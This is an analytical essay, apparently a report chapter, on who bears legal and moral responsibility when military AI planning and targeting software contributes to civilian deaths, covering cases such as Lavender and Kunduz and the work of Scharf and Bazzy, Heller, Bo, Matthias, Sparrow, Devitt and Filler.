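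Scharf and Bazzy use Gaza as their case study. Press reports say that the AI system Lavender scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled militants, and that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. Analysts reportedly often spent 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military disputes such reports. Scharf and Bazzy's strongest argument is that blaming only the analysts would miss the people who designed the system and approved such brief checks.

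The other main example is weaker. In late 2023, Israel used an experimental AI tool that analysed phone calls to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, before a strike that killed him and more than 125 civilians. Officers had reportedly approved the strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. Although the software located Biari correctly, people decided how much harm to accept. If the strike was disproportionate, existing law applies to those who ordered it.

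The main legal objection is that software cannot commit the crime that Article 28 requires, because it has no guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy themselves say that AI lacks agency and intent. Heller reports that nearly all scholars, whether they support or oppose autonomous weapons, agree that command responsibility does not apply between a human commander and a machine. Scharf and Bazzy say that judges could adapt the law without a new treaty, but Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy. A defendant would argue that the same principle rules out new forms of liability.

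It is also hard to argue that a programmer is a commander, because even one who knows exactly why the software fails cannot order an artillery battery to cease fire or discipline its crew.

Scharf and Bazzy propose a second route, which treats the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly contributed to the crimes of a group with a common purpose. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would allow conviction without proof of fault.

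The precedent would fit an engineer who knowingly helped a unit that meant to kill civilians. It fits badly when an ordinary brigade uses faulty software in good faith, because the brigade has no criminal purpose. Scharf and Bazzy also extend liability to accessories who only "should have known", a lower standard than the court applied to Katanga.

Courts can put much of the proposal into practice without calling software a subordinate, because commanders already have duties to verify targets and supervise their analysts. If a colonel sets a quota that leaves 20 seconds for each target, the quota is evidence of whether the colonel met both duties.

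### Heller and Bo on accountability gaps

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen, supports autonomous weapons wherever they can follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers. In 2023 he answered the objection that nobody could be punished for some of the unlawful killings such weapons would commit. Soldiers' honest mistakes are not war crimes either, so he thinks the objection counts against the weapons only if they make such mistakes more often than people do.

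Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, replies that neither gap is inevitable and that the comparison is misleading. There are few reliable figures on human targeting errors. People and software also make errors together, since people label the data that trains the software, and the software influences what people choose. Bo adds that the word "mistake" can hide an organisation's failures. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of a strike after which the commander blames the intelligence, while the officer who estimated the casualties blames pressure from the commander.

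Bo expects legal responsibility to depend more on failures to supervise and on foreseeable risk, and less on a direct intention to harm. She doubts that blaming the commander for everything would solve the problem. In some aviation accidents, investigators still blamed pilots after automation had taken over much of the flying.

In his 2025 reply, Heller accepts that people and machines working together deserve study, but says only evidence can show whether the software helps or hinders them. He argues that automation bias does harm only when the advice is wrong, and that when the advice is right, the problem is the person who overrules it. This is logical, but it offers limited help to a colonel who does not know in advance which advice is right. Heller does not return to accountability gaps, so he leaves Bo's argument about supervision unanswered.

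Heller's comparison works well for a single attack but leaves out the number of attacks. Suppose a force strikes 34 targets a day and 10% of the strikes are honest mistakes. If software halves the error rate but allows 340 strikes a day, the number of mistakes for which nobody is criminally liable rises from about 3 to 17 a day. The faster campaign might end the war sooner, but the error rate alone does not show whether it would.

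His argument is also stronger for identifying targets than for choosing plans. He says most of the law's central prohibitions depend on visible facts, such as whether a soldier has raised his hands. But deciding whether 42 deaths are excessive takes an evaluative judgement, as Bo rightly says. Her reply does not explain, however, how the ICC could convict on the basis of risk while Article 30 requires virtual certainty.

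### Current rules on planning software

The law of war applies to planning software as it does to any other tool, but few rules address such software specifically. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive concerns weapon systems, so it does not cover a program that only recommends courses of action, unless the update that the president ordered in June 2026 widens its scope. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles do cover such programs, but they are policy and create no criminal liability. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion piece, objects that the principles promise traceability and human judgment without explaining what happens when these conflict with the pace of operations.

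The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers more than weapons but is not binding. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, from Temple University's law school, reports growing support for the declaration but still identifies a serious accountability gap in international criminal law. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 also covers military AI in general and affirms that international law applies throughout a system's life, but it does not bind states either.

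The UN's longest-running talks, in Geneva, are about autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026) reports that governments agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write the rules, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement.

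Rules on autonomous weapons could apply to the artillery software that returns fire at the river, but probably not to the software that wrote Upstream, because the colonel approves that plan. However, Bo notes that armed forces could modify some systems that recommend targets to attack without a person's approval. A change in settings might then bring a system under the new rules, even though it selects targets in the same way as before.

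Responsible Statecraft calls for compulsory disclosure of how an algorithm reached its result when investigators review a strike, independent investigations modelled on those in aviation, and a treaty that makes states liable for civilian harm caused by AI. A treaty would take years, but an army could start disclosing on its own by keeping the algorithm's runs behind every approved attack and giving them to investigators when civilians die.

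## Moral responsibility for a decision made with AI

Even when no court could convict anyone, the families of the dead may reasonably ask who was to blame. Suppose the colonel picks Upstream from a list of plans that software wrote. At night, a tank crew on the northern road is expecting the enemy reserve and fires on a line of cars driving without lights. The cars are carrying families out of the town, and nine people die. The software had no rule for refugees, so the colonel's map had shown an empty road.

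### The conditions for blame

*Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (Devitt, 2022) sets out a standard philosophical account of blame. People deserve blame for a harm if they caused it or contributed significantly to it, and were at fault through intention to harm, recklessness or negligence (failing to consider likely harm). They must also have understood the situation, been able to act differently and made the decision freely.

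The colonel did not know about the families. Ignorance is usually an excuse, but Devitt makes an exception for people whose own actions kept them from finding out. If the staff had noted during mission analysis that residents would need a road out of town, a colonel who approved the plan without asking which road was probably negligent. If nobody had reason to expect refugees, ignorance is a much better excuse.

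The colonel's control over the outcome is harder to judge. A commander can reject every plan on the list, so in one sense the colonel had full control. But if every plan sent tanks down the northern road, choosing among them made no difference to the families. The colonel could have protected them only by noticing that all the plans used that road and asking for one that didn't.

Nobody forced the colonel to sign, but commanders can be under pressure to accept the top-ranked plan. A division might require a written explanation only from those who reject it. The software's output can add to the pressure. Devitt warns that a language model can persuade people with reasons that are sound but incomplete, and that people may be less likely to question an explanation that is easy to read. Such pressure falls well short of coercion, so it reduces the colonel's blame without removing it.

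### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, argued that some machines leave nobody who meets these conditions. The argument of Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
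2. With an ordinary machine, either the maker or the user normally has that control. If a candle burns as it should and sets fire to the house, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

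One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He thinks society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with the responsibility gap.

The third premise only partly fits planning software. A language model usually stays the same between updates, so a staff can test the version it has. But as Matthias points out, nobody can tell how a neural network will behave by looking at the numbers inside it, so some unpredictability remains.

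The first premise is less convincing if control requires predicting each result. Matthias says it would not help to know that 97% of lifts run close to their best, because that guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But people are often responsible for risks they know only as averages. A drunk driver, for example, is responsible for a crash even if he could not predict it. Similarly, a colonel who knows that 3% of a tool's plans fail takes that risk each time he uses one.

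Matthias considers having a human expert verify every output and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this because his example, a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, is meant for places without an expert. A brigade headquarters has experts, so whether planning software creates a responsibility gap there depends largely on whether they have the time and information to check its plans properly.

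Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. His first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and grieving relatives never learn who was responsible or why.

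Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers about the weapon's limits, and they cannot control a machine that learns, any more than parents can control their grown-up children. The commander did not control the weapon's choice either. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong, since it is unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares it to using child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be responsible themselves.

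Sparrow's argument depends mostly on his claim about the commander. He agrees that officers are responsible for artillery shells that land off target, because they accepted that risk when they fired. He thinks it stops being fair to hold them responsible once a machine really chooses its own targets, but he admits that he cannot say exactly what such a choice involves. Anyone who thinks the machine's "choice" is just a complicated kind of unpredictability can still hold the officer responsible, as with artillery.

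Sparrow expects human approval to avoid the problem only until battle moves too fast for people to take part in the decision. He adds that a version of the problem remains whenever people rely heavily on an AI's judgement. He asks whether a fighter pilot is responsible for shooting down an aircraft that a display wrongly marked as hostile, but leaves the question open. The colonel is in a similar position but has hours to decide.

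Sparrow objects to weapons when typically nobody is responsible for the deaths they cause. He does not object to every such death, since accidents happen in any war. His objection would not apply to planning software if investigators could usually trace its harmful mistakes to somebody's carelessness.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that commanders are responsible for choosing to use the system. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), argues that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report. He compares the commander to the captain of an American warship who is asleep when a negligent collision occurs. She still loses her command because she was supposed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her.

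This answer gives good grounds for blaming a colonel who never asked how the software handled civilians, but weak grounds for blaming one who asked every sensible question and still got a bad plan. The Navy may have good reasons to remove a captain who did nothing wrong, but removing her doesn't show that she deserved blame, so it doesn't answer Sparrow's complaint, which is about fairness.

Some philosophers suggest that a person of high enough standing could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever a machine does. An advance control directive could record the agreement. This is fairer to that person, who has volunteered, and it gives relatives someone to question, but it does not give the person any more control over the machine.

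Another reply is to share the responsibility. Filler holds developers responsible for foreseeable flaws in the design, operators for judging the situation, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it. In the example, at least five people contributed to the deaths:

| Person | Contribution | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Wrote no rule about refugees | The army had not asked for one |
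| Procurement official | Bought the software without testing it near a town | The schedule left no time |
| Staff officer | Never entered the residents' need for a road | Assumed the software covered it |
| Colonel | Did not ask about the road | The map showed it empty |
| Tank gunner | Fired on the cars | Expected enemy tanks and had seconds to decide |

Moral blame does not have to add up to 100%. If any one of the five could easily have prevented the deaths, each may deserve serious blame, even though each might say that their own share was small.

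Devitt would also hold the army itself responsible. She relies on Neta Crawford, who in 2013 distinguished genuine accidents, harm that commanders foresee and accept as a military necessity, and systemic harm, which an army's rules, procedures and training repeatedly produce. Armies tend to describe systemic harm as an accident or as one person's misconduct. If the software leaves refugees out of every plan it writes, the nine deaths are systemic harm, even though they look like an accident. Some philosophers object that an organisation cannot be a moral agent because it cannot feel guilt. An army can still apologise, pay compensation and fix its software, which is much of what the families could want from it.

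A third reply is that the gap is not new, since a tired captain could have given the colonel the same map showing an empty road. Filler points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and he blames any gap on "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not on the technology. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, likewise denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

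The captain, however, could explain the mistake, apologise for it and accept some of the blame. If software replaces the captain, either somebody else has to take on that part of the responsibility or nobody bears it. So even if the responsibility gap predates AI, it can still grow as headquarters shrink.

In a later interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias stressed a more practical obstacle, saying that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". In such cases somebody meets the conditions for blame but can't be made to answer for the harm.

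### Bad, mad and cooked apples

After soldiers kill civilians, armies often blame a few "bad apples", who meant to do it, or "mad apples", who had lost the ability to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good people an army has put in an impossible position. They may have to approve decisions faster than they can understand them, or use information they cannot check. Afterwards they suffer undeserved blame, or blame themselves more than their actions warrant.

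The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a failure largely outside their control a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In the river example, that person is probably the gunner, who fired the shot but did not put tanks and families on the same dark road.

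Devitt's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had made the car's warnings less sensitive, and a year earlier it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the impact. In the criminal case, the blame fell on the operator, not Uber. The operator had been looking at her phone, and Devitt accepts that she could have prevented the crash by watching the road. She was still at fault, although Uber had made her mistake more likely.

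Devitt's military example is the 2015 American air attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with measures such as reprimands, retraining and removal from command. Devitt says nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. One of the 12 was a general, so the example does not fit her point perfectly. But Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never got an answer.

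Before fielding a new system, an army could partly test whether a job "cooks" people by giving the colonel's screen, plan and deadline to 20 competent officers. If 18 of them overlook the refugees, the design of the job or the training is at fault. If 18 notice them, the colonel has much more to explain. Devitt suggests interviewing people after such exercises about when they felt free to use their own judgement, and when they felt capable and responsible. Their answers would help designers but would not establish who was responsible, because an officer who trusts the software too much may feel no responsibility for a mistake that was easy to catch.

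### Traceability and accountability

Makers of military software often promise a full record of who did what. Devitt notes that Palantir advertised a secure digital record of operations in its 2023 demonstration of its planning assistant, but that the public material does not explain how an operator can check the language model's output.

Filler distinguishes traceability from accountability, which such promises tend to confuse. Traceability is a technical property, the ability to reconstruct from logs and data how a system reached its output. Accountability means that a particular person has to answer for the consequences. He thinks AI can improve traceability, since software can log rejected options more reliably than a tired staff can remember them.

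In the case of the nine deaths, a log could show that the software had no data on refugees, that the colonel looked at the plan for four minutes, and that nobody opened the map layer for civilians. People still have to judge whether four minutes was careless, and for that they need to know what else the colonel was doing at the time.

A log can even help create a moral crumple zone if it records every click by the colonel and the gunner but nothing about the meeting where somebody decided to leave refugees out. Filler wants design trade-offs, shortcuts and accepted risks to be traceable to identifiable people too. To make that possible, an army has to start keeping those records when it buys the software, before anyone uses it.

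Filler also says that commanders who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable have not earned the right to delegate lethal action to it. A practical standard is that the colonel should know which situations the software has handled well in tests, which it has handled badly, and which nobody has tried. Requiring commanders to explain the inner workings of a language model would prevent anyone from using one.

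### When deaths become scores

Filler fears that confidence scores and validation checks will act as a "moral car wash", letting leaders experience violence as something a system authorised rather than something they chose. A simulation could do the same by presenting deaths as one number among many.

Suppose the staff adds the residents to the simulation, and in 300 of 1,000 runs of Upstream, nine people die on the northern road, while nobody dies in the other runs. A colonel who sees only the average, listed as "civilian harm: 2.7" between the figures for fuel and time, may give it no more thought than the fuel. "Tanks meet families in 300 runs out of 1,000" describes an event the colonel can picture and try to prevent. An experiment could easily test whether officers choose differently when they read this description instead of the average.

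*Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* reports on a semester in which officer cadets at Ludovika University of Public Service in Hungary used Major Plato, a simulation in which a language model presents ethical dilemmas and responds to their decisions. The cadets often learned which phrases the system seemed to reward, such as "proportionality", and used them where they did not fit. Some sent machines forward to protect their own soldiers and described the harm to others as "acceptable losses", without arguing that it was proportionate. But the study relies on instructors' interpretations of game records and discussions, and it has no comparison group, so the same cadets might have talked that way in an exercise on paper.

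Simulation can also increase a commander's responsibility, because it can add to the commander's knowledge and control, two of the conditions for blame. A colonel who has seen the 300 bad runs can no longer claim not to have known the risk, so going ahead without changing anything would be reckless, not just negligent. The staff can also simulate alternatives. If holding the tanks for half an hour cuts the 300 bad runs to 20, the colonel has more control over what happens to the families.

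The colonel might still be right to refuse the delay, for example if waiting would let the enemy reserve reach the bridge and kill far more people. Filler, following the philosopher Michael Walzer, says that even justified harm leaves a "moral remainder" that the person who chose the harm has to bear.

A commander who avoided the simulation so as not to know what it would show could not use that ignorance as an excuse, because Devitt's exception covers ignorance that people arrange for themselves.

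If the simulation contained no refugees, as in the original story, its results would have misinformed the colonel, and more of the blame would belong to whoever left the residents out without saying so.

### Evidence on moral distance

The evidence on drone crews mostly contradicts the common expectation that people who kill from far away will treat it like a video game. James Johnson, writing for the European Leadership Network, reports that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with the people they target, and that many have long-term mental health problems like those of soldiers in traditional combat. Devitt cites a 2019 U.S. Air Force study in which about 6% of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, and other research that found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews than among pilots of ordinary aircraft. She adds that most drone pilots have neither the disorder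 nor moral injury.

These figures do not measure how carefully crews think about killing, and some of the stress may come from working alone or from going home to their families after each shift. But the findings count against the idea that physical distance alone makes people indifferent.

Findings from studies of drone crews apply only partly to planning. Drone crews may watch one person for hours and then see the strike, whereas a planner sees symbols on a map and a table of results. If long observation makes a target seem human to a drone pilot, a planner lacks that observation. The studies therefore give little reassurance about headquarters staff, who need to be studied separately.

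Commanders moved symbols on maps long before they had computers, so distance from the people their decisions affect is not new. Software might increase that distance by replacing an argument among officers, one of whom might have mentioned the affected families, with a finished table.

Devitt suggests that AI could protect people from moral injury by limiting how much disturbing footage each of them sees, or spreading it across a team. That may be humane for analysts who review damage all day. It is a worse idea for the commander who decides on the next attack, because the footage may show the effects of the last one.

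### Could AI advice improve moral decisions?

Commanders make moral decisions in conditions where human judgement is often poor. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns in its planning handbook that commanders tend to leave out important guidance as an operation goes on, because of fatigue, lack of sleep and shrinking deadlines. Software could track terrain, weather and civilians when a tired colonel cannot. With the colonel's consent, it could also monitor their sleep and reaction times and suggest rest before an important decision.

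Devitt describes a study of how soldiers come to harm civilians, in which the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, examined over 2,000 real incidents and proposed more specific uses for AI. It could warn of civilians moving into an area, detect that a scene has changed since somebody estimated the likely harm or that a force has lost track of the right vehicle, and recognise protected symbols such as those on hospitals. A warning about civilians moving into the area might have saved the families on the northern road. The incidents show where such warnings would be useful, but not how often the software would get them right.

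Filler argues that refusing to use AI can be wrong for the same reason. A commander who keeps using a familiar method when a more discriminating one is available accepts avoidable deaths to feel morally safe. But he says a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. To choose between the two, a commander needs evidence of how each performs in similar conditions.

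Lekea, Lekeas and Topalnakos (2023), in *Exploring Enhanced Military Ethics and Legal Compliance through Automated Insights*, tried to measure the benefit at the Hellenic Air Force Academy. In a shooting game, 113 second-year cadets had 15 to 25 seconds to decide whether each person in a series of images was a lawful target. Fifty-two cadets worked alone, and 61 wore a headset that sounded an alarm when an AI judged that they should probably hold fire.

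The unaided cadets engaged people they should not have targeted 9% of the time at the easiest level and 17% at the hardest. Of those with the headset, 78% followed its advice. The paper gives no rate of wrong targets for this group, so it does not show that the headset helped. The AI's success rate was 86%, which suggests that cadets who always followed its advice would have made about as many mistakes as those working alone.

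The cadets' behaviour also differed from participants' stated beliefs. Across the whole experiment, 76% of participants said they did not trust AI to make decisions, and participants generally wanted a success rate above 95% before they would accept its suggestions.

In a second part of the experiment, Lekea and colleagues asked 44 older cadets to plan an operation against terrorists in a crowded London shopping area, with a human legal adviser available. Before deciding, 89% consulted the adviser, though 72% said they would rather have talked it over with a comrade. Cadets evidently want advice on such decisions, but this part did not test whether software could provide it.

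### Practical wisdom

Good advice from AI may still harm the commander who receives it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff School, base this argument on Aristotle. Practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) is the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and to choose well. People acquire it by repeatedly making such choices. Commanders who leave these choices to software get used to not deliberating, so their judgement may weaken even while their decisions improve.

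Ringquist and Thompson do not measure this effect, known as moral deskilling. A similar worry is that junior officers will stop learning to plan, but moral deskilling would be harder to notice. A planner soon finds out that a bridge was late, but may never hear that a route put families in danger.

*Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* contrasts two explanations of how moral skill could decline. The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks people lose it when machines do the moral work for them. Sigurd Hovd puts more of the blame on institutions, which decide what counts as good performance. The cadets who learned to please Major Plato fit Hovd's explanation quite well, since they were responding to what the system seemed to reward. Other cadets gave fuller reasons as the semester went on, and several referred to the simulation when explaining their decisions in later field exercises.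 The study concludes that such tools can build judgement if instructors ask for reasons and discuss them afterwards.

Even if moral deskilling is real, commanders may still have good reason to use the software. Suppose an officer notices 60% of the groups of civilians that a plan would endanger, and an alert system detects 90%, independently of the officer. Together they detect 96%. If years of relying on the system reduce the officer's own rate to 20%, the two together still detect 92%, far more than the officer's original 60%. But if the enemy jams the network, the officer has to work alone and notices only 20%. Ringquist and Thompson therefore want officers to keep using AI, but to train both with and without it.
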